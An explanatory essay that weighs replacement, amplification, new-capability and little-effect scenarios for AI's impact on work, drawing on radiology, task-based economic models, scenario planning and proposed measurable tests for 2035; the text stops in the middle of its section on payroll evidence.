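# Three scenarios for AI and work: replacement, amplification and new capabilities, and how to weigh and use them

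## Tasks, jobs and the reasons for thinking in scenarios

Artificial intelligence (AI) may do existing work in place of people, so that employers need fewer of them (replacement). It may help people do more or better work while they keep their jobs (amplification). Or it may produce things that people could not produce before (new capabilities). In a fourth scenario, little effect, AI changes work and output only slightly. The difference matters to anyone who hires, invests or sets taxes, but nobody yet knows which one will occur.

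Radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, are the usual test case. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* compares that remark with what happened next. The job can illustrate each of the three scenarios.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, described the replacement scenario in March 2026. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace...*, he wants AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to look only at the ones it flags, once regulators allow it. David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, told the same meeting that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his system's AI is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That figure does not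 show whether the AI reads better than a doctor, because most women screened have no cancer and almost any reader's negative results would nearly always be right. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients.

Under amplification the radiologist keeps her job and gets through more scans, because software sorts the urgent ones to the top, measures the tumors and drafts the report. The American record so far looks more like this. The number of radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in a decade, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026), and there is still a shortage of them. Their average income reached $520,000 in 2025, over 48 percent above the 2015 level according to Mousa. In November 2026 Diagnostic Imaging's *Embracing the Potential of AI in Radiology* (2026) still described rising imaging volumes and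 too few staff. AI has not yet shrunk the profession, but these figures don't establish that AI made it grow, because Americans have also grown older over those years and more of them have health insurance.

New capabilities would mean that the radiologist's department finds things it used to miss. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic ran an AI model called REDMOD on nearly 2,000 abdominal CT scans that doctors had originally read as normal, including some from patients who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. The model detected 73 percent of those cancers, at a median of about 16 months before diagnosis, which was nearly twice the rate of specialists reading the same scans without it. Since the specialists caught some of the cancers, only those that the model found and they missed count as a new capability. A further study will follow patients forward in time to measure false alarms and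 whether earlier detection helps them.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In each version, the outcome depends on what happens to particular parts of the radiologist's work, which is why economists who study automation start from tasks. A task is one kind of work, such as checking a contract or asking a patient about past illnesses, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, adds a smaller unit, the instance, which is one performance of a task. AI spreads instance by instance, with some contracts getting an AI review and others not, so a task can stay partly automated for years.

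Reading mammograms is one of a radiologist's tasks. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) points out that the American occupational database O*NET lists twenty-six others, including comforting a worried patient and agreeing on a care plan with other doctors. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do at least some of the tasks in most of them, but not all of the tasks in any. The study predates the language models now in use, so the number of tasks machine learning can do is almost certainly higher today.

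A count of tasks also leaves out how long each one takes. Mousa cites researchers who followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that the radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. A radiologist who works from home and reads scans all day has a much narrower set of tasks, and more to fear from software that can do the same. Content moderation is narrower still. By Mousa's figures, machines make 94 percent of the decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram.

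Whether a machine hurts or helps a worker depends first on whether the two are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if a fall in the machine's price reduces demand for the worker, and complements if it raises that demand. A robot cashier substitutes for a human cashier, while a bulldozer complements its driver.

AI can be both a substitute and a complement within one job. In Korinek and colleagues' model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single instance of a task, and whichever is cheaper does the work. Suppose a lawyer costs $100 an hour and reviews two contracts in that time. AI then takes over any review it can do for less than $50. Across different tasks, the model treats people and machines as complements, since a quick contract review is worth little if nobody negotiates the contract.

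Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the relative use of two things when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 between tasks. At that value, halving the relative price of one task raises its relative quantity by only about 41 percent, so relative spending on it falls by about 29 percent. A larger share of spending then goes to the tasks that stayed expensive, which are mostly the ones people still do. Published estimates range from below one to above one, and with an elasticity above one, spending would shift toward the automated tasks instead.

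The effect on jobs also depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. The hours of work an employer needs equal output divided by output per hour, so higher productivity reduces jobs only if output grows more slowly than productivity. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but the number of pilots rose because cheaper and faster flights attracted so many new travelers. Economists call demand elastic when the quantity people buy rises by a larger percentage than the price falls.

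Radiology went through something similar in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa reports that radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging use per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60 percent, and no radiologists lost their jobs. She considers this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of something in total.

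Her numbers fit that explanation better for X-rays than for CT. If the number of images grows by 60 percent, a 27 percent gain in speed for X-rays still leaves about a quarter more hours of reading, while a 98 percent gain for CT cuts the hours by about a fifth. The comparison is rough, since it applies speed gains from one Canadian hospital to American totals, and CT use may well have grown faster than imaging as a whole. Still, growing demand may only partly explain why the jobs survived, and the work that fills the other 64 percent of the day could plausibly explain the rest.

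Technology also adds tasks to jobs. A generation ago, nobody had to monitor how radiologists use AI, and nobody had the title of chief medical AI officer. Nina Kottler, who holds that title at a radiology technology company, told Knowable Magazine that someone should track how often each radiologist accepts the AI's answer. If a doctor agrees 99 times in 100 with a tool that is right 95 times in 100, someone should talk to the doctor about it.

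Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the creation of such work the reinstatement effect and contrast it with the displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks that people did. They concluded from American industry data that employment grew more slowly over the preceding three decades because displacement had sped up, reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly than before. The rate at which new tasks appear therefore varies and does not always match the rate at which old ones disappear.

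One measure of the result for the whole economy is productivity, the value of output per hour worked. An office that produces $1,000 of value in ten hours has a productivity of $100 an hour. If AI cuts the time to five hours, productivity rises to $200 an hour. Productivity rises under both replacement and amplification, so we can't tell from a productivity boom alone which of the two is under way.

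The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital. In the United States it is about 60 percent. In the most extreme case that Korinek and colleagues consider, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the labor share falls to 45 percent. For every 100 dollars the economy would have produced without AI, it then produces 132, and workers as a group receive about 59 dollars instead of 60.

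### Automation and augmentation

The distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that adds to what they can do owes much to Brynjolfsson's essay. Its title refers to Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, a test that a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that researchers have pursued imitation for decades, and that a machine that imitates people well is a good substitute for them. He calls this use of AI automation, and uses augmentation for AI that extends human abilities.

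He cares about the difference mainly because it affects bargaining power. Workers who complement the machines remain indispensable, so they can insist on a share of what they help to produce. Those whom machines can replace lose that power and would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines, however rich the economy became. In the trap, people without power have no way to improve their position. He thinks that technologists, managers and governments all have excessive incentives to push toward it.

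A figure in Brynjolfsson (2022), published in *Daedalus*, shows three nested areas. The smallest contains the human tasks that machines could automate. It lies inside the larger area of tasks that humans can do, which lies inside a far larger area of new tasks that humans can do with the help of machines.

The sizes reflect Brynjolfsson's argument, not a measurement. He draws the outer area so large because most of the value created since antiquity has come from new goods and services, and because 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. He illustrates the first point with an imagined ancient Greece where machines do all the work. This history is good evidence about earlier machines, but Brynjolfsson himself warns, after telling the story of the pilots, that the technologies now under development differ from those of the past.

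In the essay, augmentation covers two different things. The jet pilot and the bulldozer driver are cases of amplification, because they produce more of something that people already had. Amazon, another of his examples, is closer to new capabilities, since it offered book buyers a selection, reviews and round-the-clock access that no existing shop could match.

Amplification and new capabilities are worth separating because they have different limits. Amplification depends on how much more of the existing product people want, whereas a new capability needs a market that may not exist yet, and it may not provide jobs for the people who did the older work. The outer area of the figure also has a human in every new task, but REDMOD runs automatically on scans taken for other reasons, and valuable new results could involve very few people. Those results would count as new capabilities without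 being augmentation in Brynjolfsson's sense.

Brynjolfsson acknowledges that most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation, and that much depends on how people deploy them. For example, the mammogram reader that would replace radiologists in Katz's hospitals might let a poorer hospital offer more screening than it can now afford.

The smallest area has certainly grown since 2022. At the end of 2026, general-purpose AI models write text and computer code and pass the American medical licensing and bar exams. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes radiology systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumors, flag findings a doctor might miss and, in some cases, produce a preliminary interpretation. Physical work has changed less. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) noted in May that robots still had trouble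 folding laundry, and that in most sectors fewer than 10 percent of American businesses were using AI.

### Scenarios, forecasts and probabilities

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as that the United States will have 5 percent more radiologists in 2030, while a scenario describes what could happen if stated assumptions hold. If the number of radiologists falls, the forecast was wrong, but a scenario in which the number rises may still have been sound. A scenario is flawed if its consequences do not follow from its assumptions, or if the assumptions did not deserve to be taken seriously. Korinek and colleagues write that their own three scenarios "are not predictions".

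Scenario planning grew out of the American strategist Herman Kahn's work after the Second World War, and the oil company Shell made it famous. During the oil crises of the 1970s, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack developed plausible stories at Shell about the business environment (Harvard Business Review, 2013). *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) reports that one of Shell's scenarios anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, but that the scenarios influenced the company far more once its senior leaders took charge of them.

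Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts fail at the major shifts, when a company most needs them, because forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) takes up this argument. Wack did not claim that forecasts are always wrong, and Shell's had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s.

Forecasters do not even agree with one another about AI. According to AI Frontiers, published estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years, while one of Anton Korinek's scenarios reaches economic growth of 18 percent a year. AI Frontiers calls this a 25-fold difference, but that understates the gap, because the first number is a total for the decade and the second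 is an annual rate.

The gap comes from disagreement about whether AI will master tasks that lack a clear measure of success, how far regulation and liability will slow its use, and whether it can automate research. The data have not yet settled these questions. Korinek and colleagues observe that the small effects on the labor market to date are equally consistent with a future of modest change and with the first years of an extreme one. Meanwhile, governments have to write budgets and set pension obligations. They risk a debt crisis if they borrow against an AI boom that never comes, but may have nothing ready for mass unemployment if they plan for modest change.

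One way to decide under these conditions is to weight scenarios by probability. The planner lists futures that do not overlap and together cover every possibility, assigns them probabilities that add up to 100 percent, and works out what each would mean for the decision. Not everyone agrees with assigning probabilities. Korinek and colleagues attach none to their scenarios, and planners in Shell's tradition have preferred to ask whether a story is plausible.

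A hypothetical hospital group employs 100 radiologists and wants to know how many it will need in ten years. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Radiologists needed | Probability × number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 25% | 60 | 15 |
| Amplification | 40% | 115 | 46 |
| New capabilities | 15% | 120 | 18 |
| Little effect | 20% | 105 | 21 |
| Weighted average | 100% | | 100 |

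None of the four scenarios requires 100 radiologists, but their average is exactly 100, the present staff, so the hospital would change nothing if it relied on a single forecast built from these numbers. It has a three-in-four chance of needing more radiologists than it has and a one-in-four chance of needing far fewer. Because radiologists take years to train, it has to choose the number of training places before it knows whether it will need more or fewer.

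## Defining the scenarios so that they can be told apart

The hospital group's table works only if its four rows cover every outcome without overlapping, and if someone could say in ten years which row came true. The everyday meanings of replacement, amplification and new capabilities are too loose for that, so anyone who wants to put probabilities on them first has to decide exactly what each scenario describes and by what date.

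### Tasks, occupations or the whole economy

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to Korinek and colleagues' paper, describes a nurse whose work AI affects in several ways on a single shift. AI may replace her at charting patients' vital signs, and it amplifies her work by helping her draft discharge instructions. It can't bathe a patient. It also gives her new work, such as checking how well an AI ranks incoming patients by urgency. A scenario about tasks would therefore never simply come true or fail to, because only the shares of tasks that AI replaces, amplifies, leaves alone or creates would change.

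Governments already count the people in each occupation, which makes occupations seem a more promising measure, but these counts are a poorer guide to the work people do now that they use AI to do parts of each other's jobs. If a marketing manager writes her own software, for example, the number of programmers doesn't reflect that work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* sorted a random sample of work-related ChatGPT messages by the occupation that has traditionally done the task. It found that 61.5 percent concerned things nearly everyone does, like writing emails, 21.8 percent concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8 percent concerned a different one. Among the messages specific to an occupation, more than four in ten concerned an occupation other than the user's.

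Probabilities are easiest to assign to scenarios for one country's whole economy, because it can end up in only one state. But a national scenario does not determine what happens to a single employer. The number of radiologists could grow even in a country where AI replaces most office workers. The staff numbers in the hospital's table are therefore conditional forecasts, meaning they apply only if a stated scenario comes true, and the hospital has to work out each one separately.

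### Rivals, shares or phases

The three kinds of change can happen together in one economy. *Quantifying technology's role in transforming the economy* (2024), from the investment firm Vanguard, splits the swings in American productivity growth since 1891 into efficiency, augmentation and transformation. Efficiency means advances that raise output per worker, usually by automating tasks. Augmentation covers machines such as power tools and personal computers, which raise both productivity and employment. Transformation means general-purpose technologies like electricity, which spread through most industries and eventually upend them. At its peak in the 1920s, electricity raised trend productivity growth by about 0.8 percentage points. Over the whole period, augmentation mattered much less than the other two.

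These definitions are useful because they refer to output and employment, which anyone can look up. If every decade contains some augmentation, nobody can sensibly give a probability for augmentation itself, but they can give one for the claim that it will be the largest part of the mix in a given year. This is why the word "mainly" matters in the definition of replacement, in which AI mainly does existing work in place of people.

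Vanguard's economists have also described the three scenarios as successive phases. In February, Vanguard's *How AI will reshape work, not replace it* (2026) listed automation, the amplification of human skills and new industries side by side. By June, Vanguard (2026) had put them in order. In this account, AI is now in an automation phase, where it "simply replaces human tasks". It must pass through an augmentation phase, where it makes workers better at their jobs, before it leads to products and industries that nobody has yet imagined.

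Less than six weeks later, another Vanguard economist described the present differently. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, compares today's language models to the cash machines of the 1980s, which automated some of a bank teller's tasks without eliminating the job. Each branch needed fewer tellers and became cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of American tellers stayed roughly stable from 1980 to 2010. Then customers began to bank by phone. The share who mainly used a branch fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025, and the number of tellers fell too. Schickling thinks fears of widespread job loss are probably overblown, but in his example amplification came first and replacement afterward, the opposite of the order his colleagues gave in June.

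Planners need to set a date for their forecast, but they don't need to adopt either order of phases. A prediction of amplification for bank tellers, for example, would have been right for 2005 and wrong for 2025. If the date is 2035, the dispute over phases becomes one about how far along the economy will be by then. Under Vanguard's sequence, the economy would have reached new capabilities by 2035 if change is fast, but would still be in amplification if it is slow.

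### Why the list needs a fourth entry

Replacement, amplification and new capabilities all assume that AI matters a great deal, and it might not. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the Wharton Budget Model that AI will have made the American economy only 1.5 percent larger by 2035. In *The promise and peril of AI* (2026), Lascelles, chief economist at RBC Global Asset Management, gives a 25 percent probability to AI being a "minor general-purpose technology". In that scenario, AI's progress slows or stops, its factual errors prove hard to cure, and it adds perhaps 0.25 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He gives 45 percent to AI being a major technology like electricity and 30 percent to it being an unprecedented disruptor.

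Leaving out the small case can inflate the probabilities of the other three scenarios. In the hospital's invented table, those three total 80 percent. A planner who scales them up to 100 raises replacement from 25 percent to 31 and amplification from 40 to 50, without new evidence for either.

### Kind and speed

Lascelles sorts his futures mainly by the size of AI's impact. Many published sets of scenarios similarly vary how fast AI advances or how far it spreads, and either leave its effect on workers open or let that effect change with the speed of AI's progress.

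In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI handles 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, compared with 12 percent in the substantial scenario and nearly a third in the extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). AI mostly replaces workers in the two larger scenarios, but the economists chose to pair greater reach with replacement. In their model, the automation share, which is the fraction of AI-performed work that AI does without a worker, is a separate input from the number of tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it improves each task. They could have combined extreme reach with a low automation share. None of their three scenarios does, so a reader could easily conclude that powerful AI means replacement.

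Karger and colleagues deliberately defined their scenarios by what AI can do, not by how widely it is used, and told respondents so. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, members of the public and people with a record of accurate forecasting about three speeds of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents forecast economic growth and employment under each scenario.

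The researchers could therefore ask how much of the experts' disagreement came from different views about the speed of AI progress. They found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came instead from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Cunningham had argued in 2025 that speed was the main source.

The speed of AI progress still affects how likely each scenario is. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) points out that the case for new jobs weakens if AI improves quickly, because machines may then take the new tasks as well. A careful forecaster would give replacement different probabilities under slow and rapid progress.

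### Four other ways to divide the future

Other writers make different distinctions. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) defines its scenarios by combining the speed of AI progress with the readiness of workers. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, combines the scale and speed of AI's impact with companies' purpose in using it. Tawil sorts people's opinions by two questions. Richmond's *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026) sorts 921 American occupations for OpenAI.

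| Scheme | Axes or questions | Results |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, jobs in 2030 | AI progress: incremental or exponential. Workers with AI skills: few or many | Supercharged Progress (exponential, many); Age of Displacement (exponential, few); Co-Pilot Economy (incremental, many); Stalled Progress (incremental, few) |
| O'Reilly, the economy | Impact: gradual or fast. Use: efficiency or doing more | Augmentation Economy (gradual, more); Slow Squeeze (gradual, efficiency); Displacement Crisis (fast, efficiency); Great Transformation (fast, more) |
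| Tawil, opinions | When will AI do many work tasks reliably? How strong is job creation? | Alarmed (5–10 years, weak): Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek, Sam Altman, Mustafa Suleyman. Patient (over 10 years, moderate): Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu. Excited (views on timing vary, strong): Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor |
| Richmond, occupations | Can people use AI extensively in the job? Does that probably reduce the workers needed? Could the work go on with far fewer people involved? | High automation risk, 18% of jobs; will reorganize, 24%; grow with AI, 12%; less immediate change, 46% |

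The World Economic Forum's grid is the hardest to match with replacement, amplification and new capabilities because it sorts futures partly by workers' skills, which are a cause of what happens to workers, not the outcome. In Stalled Progress, AI advances slowly, but companies short of skilled staff still automate and many displaced workers move into worse jobs, so it describes a slow form of replacement. In Supercharged Progress, new industries appear while many occupations disappear and wages fall sharply in most sectors, so it fits the everyday meaning of both replacement and new capabilities.

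O'Reilly's second axis comes closest to a distinction of kind. He considered using AI's capability and its adoption as his two axes, then merged them because deployment seemed to be the bottleneck. This freed the other axis for the choice between doing the same work more cheaply and doing more. However, "more" includes both new capabilities, such as a newly designed drug for a lung disease, and amplification, such as a health company that wants to serve far more elderly patients.

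In Tawil's scheme, the alarmed expect replacement, while the excited expect a combination of amplification and new capabilities. The patient expect little effect for the next decade and gradual change after that. Tawil writes that reality could contain elements of all three, or that the patient could be right until a research breakthrough suddenly proves another camp right. Not everyone in these camps is making a prediction. Autor, an economist at MIT, describes his hopeful case as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

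Richmond's 18 percent is the share of today's jobs that she places in one category, not the probability of replacement, and she says that the categories are not forecasts of job losses. The shares also vary by region. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* applies the same method to more than 2,600 European occupations and finds a smaller share at high risk of automation and a larger share likely to reorganize.

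Much of the sorting depends on how much demand grows when a service gets cheaper, and Richmond relied on estimates of this from one of OpenAI's own language models. The result can be unreliable, as the case of software developers shows. She lists them among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which is a reason to expect more of them, but OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganize, the category for jobs where demand grows too little to offset higher productivity.

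### Definitions that an outsider could check in 2035

A better test would use only measurements, with thresholds set in advance. The following version compares the United States in 2035 with 2025. The thresholds are invented for illustration, though some draw on published estimates.

The planner first publishes a list of exposed occupations, those in which AI can already do a large share of the tasks. The list comes first because anyone who drew it up in 2035 could pick occupations to suit the answer. The first measure compares the total payroll of these occupations (the number of workers multiplied by their average pay after inflation) with the payroll of all other occupations. Suppose that employment in exposed occupations falls by 5 percent and pay rises by 4 percent, while elsewhere employment rises by 5 percent and pay by 12 percent. The exposed payroll then shrinks by about 1 percent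 and the other grows by nearly 18 percent. Relative to the other payroll, the exposed payroll has fallen by 16 percent, much more than the 5 percent fall in employment.

The second measure is the labor share, now about 60 percent. In Anthropic's three scenarios it is 59.4, 56.1 and 45.2 percent in 2030, so a threshold of 57 percent separates the modest scenario from the other two.

The third is output per hour, compared with a no-AI projection that the planner writes down today. With a threshold of 3 percent, both the Wharton estimate and Lascelles' minor technology would count as having little effect, since 0.25 points a year adds up to about 2.5 percent over a decade.

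The last is the share of AI's annual value to customers that comes from products that nobody could have bought in 2025 at any price. The first treatment for a disease would count, but legal advice that became affordable for a corner shop would not, because large companies could already buy it. No official statistic measures this share, so an outsider would have to judge a sample of products one by one.

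The planner reads the table from the top and stops at the first row that fits.

| Scenario | Test in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Little effect | Output per hour is less than 3% above the projection, exposed payroll is less than 10% behind, and the labor share is above 57% |
| New capabilities | More than half of AI's value comes from new products |
| Replacement | Exposed payroll is at least 10% behind, or the labor share is 57% or lower |
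| Amplification | Everything else |

Every possible result falls into exactly one row, so the probabilities can add up to 100 percent. If 2035 looked like 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, the result would count as "little effect". Their substantial and extreme scenarios would count as replacement if new products supplied no more than half of the gain. None of the three would count as amplification.

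The rules have some awkward consequences. A future like Supercharged Progress, with great inventions and mass layoffs, could count as new capabilities. That label might suit an investor but would mislead a labor ministry, so all four measures are worth recording, not only the winning row. Payroll can also hold steady while jobs disappear, if the remaining workers earn much more. The labor share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The output test is probably the weakest, because an error of 0.3 percentage points a year in the original projection adds up to about 3 percent over ten years, as much as the threshold.

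### One engineer who does a team's work

In a hypothetical software firm, one engineer with AI now produces what five used to produce. In a randomized trial at Procter & Gamble that Tawil describes, individual employees with AI matched teams of only two without it on real product-development problems. The same productivity gain could lead to either of two scenarios that O'Reilly describes. He puts a programmer who ships "features that used to take a team" under the Augmentation Economy, and the payments company Block under the Displacement Crisis. Block cut 40 percent of its staff after its chief executive said that smaller teams could do the same work.

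They differ in what happens to the other four engineers. If the firm dismisses them, sells the same amount of software and doubles the remaining engineer's pay, its payroll for engineers falls by 60 percent. This resembles Tawil's example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant, where productivity rises and employment falls because the technology creates too little new work. If the firm keeps all five engineers and customers buy five times as much software, that is amplification. If the one engineer builds something that no team could have built before, the product counts toward new capabilities, regardless of whether anyone lost a job.

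Richmond's estimates suggest that demand for software would grow strongly if its price fell by 10 percent, but the labor cost here may have fallen by 80 percent. She herself warns that AI could make some kinds of output so abundant that demand no longer keeps up.

One firm's records aren't enough to tell which scenario has arrived, because the four engineers may find work elsewhere. If cheaper software leads other companies to hire them at similar pay, the firm's records will fit replacement while the payroll of exposed occupations holds up. If they retrain as electricians, that payroll falls, and enough such moves would put the country in the replacement row even if everyone who moved found a job. The test is less sensitive to moves between exposed occupations. If the four engineers become financial analysts on the same salary, the total payroll doesn't change, although each of them has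 lost an occupation.

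## Replacement: AI does the work instead of people

The four dismissed engineers can find other jobs at similar pay only if there is still enough work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. There was enough after earlier waves of automation. People who expect replacement think AI could be the first technology to leave too little of it. Their strongest argument begins with a question about the human brain.

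### A ceiling on the complexity of human work

In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) asked whether there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do. If there is no limit, workers can keep moving to harder tasks as machines take over the easier ones. If there is one, AI may eventually reach it and become artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do every task people can. Workers would then have no harder tasks to move to. Korinek did not claim to know the answer, and he gave each of three cases a chance of more than 10 percent: no AGI, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within five.

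Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this question by dividing work into elementary tasks, far smaller than the ones in O*NET, and ranking them by how much computing a machine needs to perform each one. Walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, needs much more computing than adding up numbers in a spreadsheet. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computing power grows.

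Korinek and Suh divide work into such small tasks that they regard new jobs as new combinations of old elementary tasks. Writing prompts for an AI model, for example, means deciding what you want, typing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do long before AI models existed. If machines can do all the elementary tasks, they can also do a new job as soon as somebody invents it, so the reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new work, no longer helps workers. The exception is work that people want other people to do, such as a priest's or a judge's. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

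In their model, wages can fall well before machines reach the ceiling. Suppose there are four units of machinery per worker (an invented number) and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the value they use in their simulations. If *a* is the share of tasks that machines do, then

output per worker = 1 / (*a*²/4 + (1 − *a*)²)

wage = (output per worker × (1 − *a*))²

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
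|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines make the economy more productive and it still needs scarce human labor for everything else. The wage peaks when machines do about 55 percent of the tasks. After that, the crowding of workers into the remaining tasks outweighs the productivity gains. At 80 percent, each remaining task has five times as many workers as at the start, and the wage is back to its starting level of 1.00 even though output has grown fivefold. From then on, people and machines are interchangeable at the margin, so a worker earns only what it would cost to rent a machine for the same work.

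The table keeps the amount of machinery fixed. In reality, high returns would encourage people to build more, which would make labor scarce again and push wages up. Korinek and Suh therefore simulate several versions of a race between automation and investment. When there is no ceiling and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, output grows at about 2 percent a year and wages keep rising. When machines reach a ceiling after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If they reach it after five years, wages collapse in about the third year.

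The lack of a ceiling on how complex human tasks can get doesn't fully protect workers either. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse and start to recover only around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as certain minerals, wages eventually fall however complex human tasks can get.

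### From a cheaper machine to a lower wage

Replacement starts inside a firm, when AI becomes cheaper than a worker at some task. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) argues that, before comparing AI with a wage, the firm should add to the price of the AI service a share of the cost of developing the system and the expected cost of unreliable answers, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. Workers also cost more than their wages, because they make mistakes, miss days and quit.

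In an invented example, a claims handler costs an insurer $20 per claim and her mistakes cost another $1, for a total of $21. An AI system costs $2 million to set up, $4 per claim to run and $6 per claim in expected mistakes. For an insurer with a million claims, setup adds $2 per claim, so the AI costs $12 per claim and the insurer switches. With 100,000 claims, setup adds $20 per claim, so the AI costs $30 and the handlers keep their jobs. If the setup cost then halves, the AI costs the smaller insurer $20 per claim and it switches too. In Banerjee and colleagues' basic model, the cheapest option gets the whole task, so a small change in cost can move all of the work at once.

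Replacing a worker with a machine usually saves little at first, because the switch happens when the two cost nearly the same. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that the gains come later, because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that in American industries, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. At that rate, a worker who costs slightly more than a machine for the same work this year would cost much more than the machine in ten years.

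The insurer now needs fewer handlers, unless cheaper insurance attracts enough new customers to offset the drop. Either the handlers' pay or their number has to fall. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so they usually stop hiring first. Handlers who can't find work in insurance apply for other office jobs, where they compete with current workers and hold down pay in occupations that AI may not have affected.

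The money that used to pay the handlers goes to the AI supplier, the insurer's shareholders or, if competition forces prices down, the insurer's customers. Workers get some of it back as customers. How much they get back in total depends on who owns the machines. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which machines improve by learning from data. In that model, growth becomes explosive while long-run wages stagnate.

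Any of these steps can fail to happen. Banerjee and colleagues stress that exposure, adoption, task reassignment and job loss are separate stages, so a list of tasks that AI can do is weak evidence about employment.

### Lost wages and lost demand

Some people who expect replacement also fear a loop in which workers who lose their wages buy less, so firms sell less and cut more staff, and spending falls further. Korinek and Suh can't test this with their model, because they assume that everything produced is sold and that everyone finds work at some wage. Nobody is unemployed in their simulations, even when wages collapse.

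A simple example shows how far such a loop could go. Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from wages to profits. Workers would have spent $90 billion of it, while owners spend or invest $50 billion, so total demand falls by $40 billion, and so does the income of the people who would have received that money. If people cut their spending by 60 cents for each dollar of income they lose, demand falls by another $24 billion, then by $14.4 billion, and so on until the total reaches $100 billion, two and a half times the first loss. The loop then dies out. It would keep going only if people cut their spending by as much as their income fell, or if firms answered each drop in sales with another big round of automation.

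Several things could stop it sooner. Owners may invest their profits in data centers and power plants, and the people who build those earn wages. Falling prices let the remaining wages buy more. Central banks can cut interest rates, and governments can tax profits and send the money to households. The danger is greatest if jobs disappear quickly while profits go unspent and governments are slow to react. Even if spending recovered, the old jobs might not return, because machines could meet the extra demand.

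### What payroll records show

If firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, replacement should first hurt people looking for their first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by GPT-4's ratings of how exposed their tasks are to language models, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

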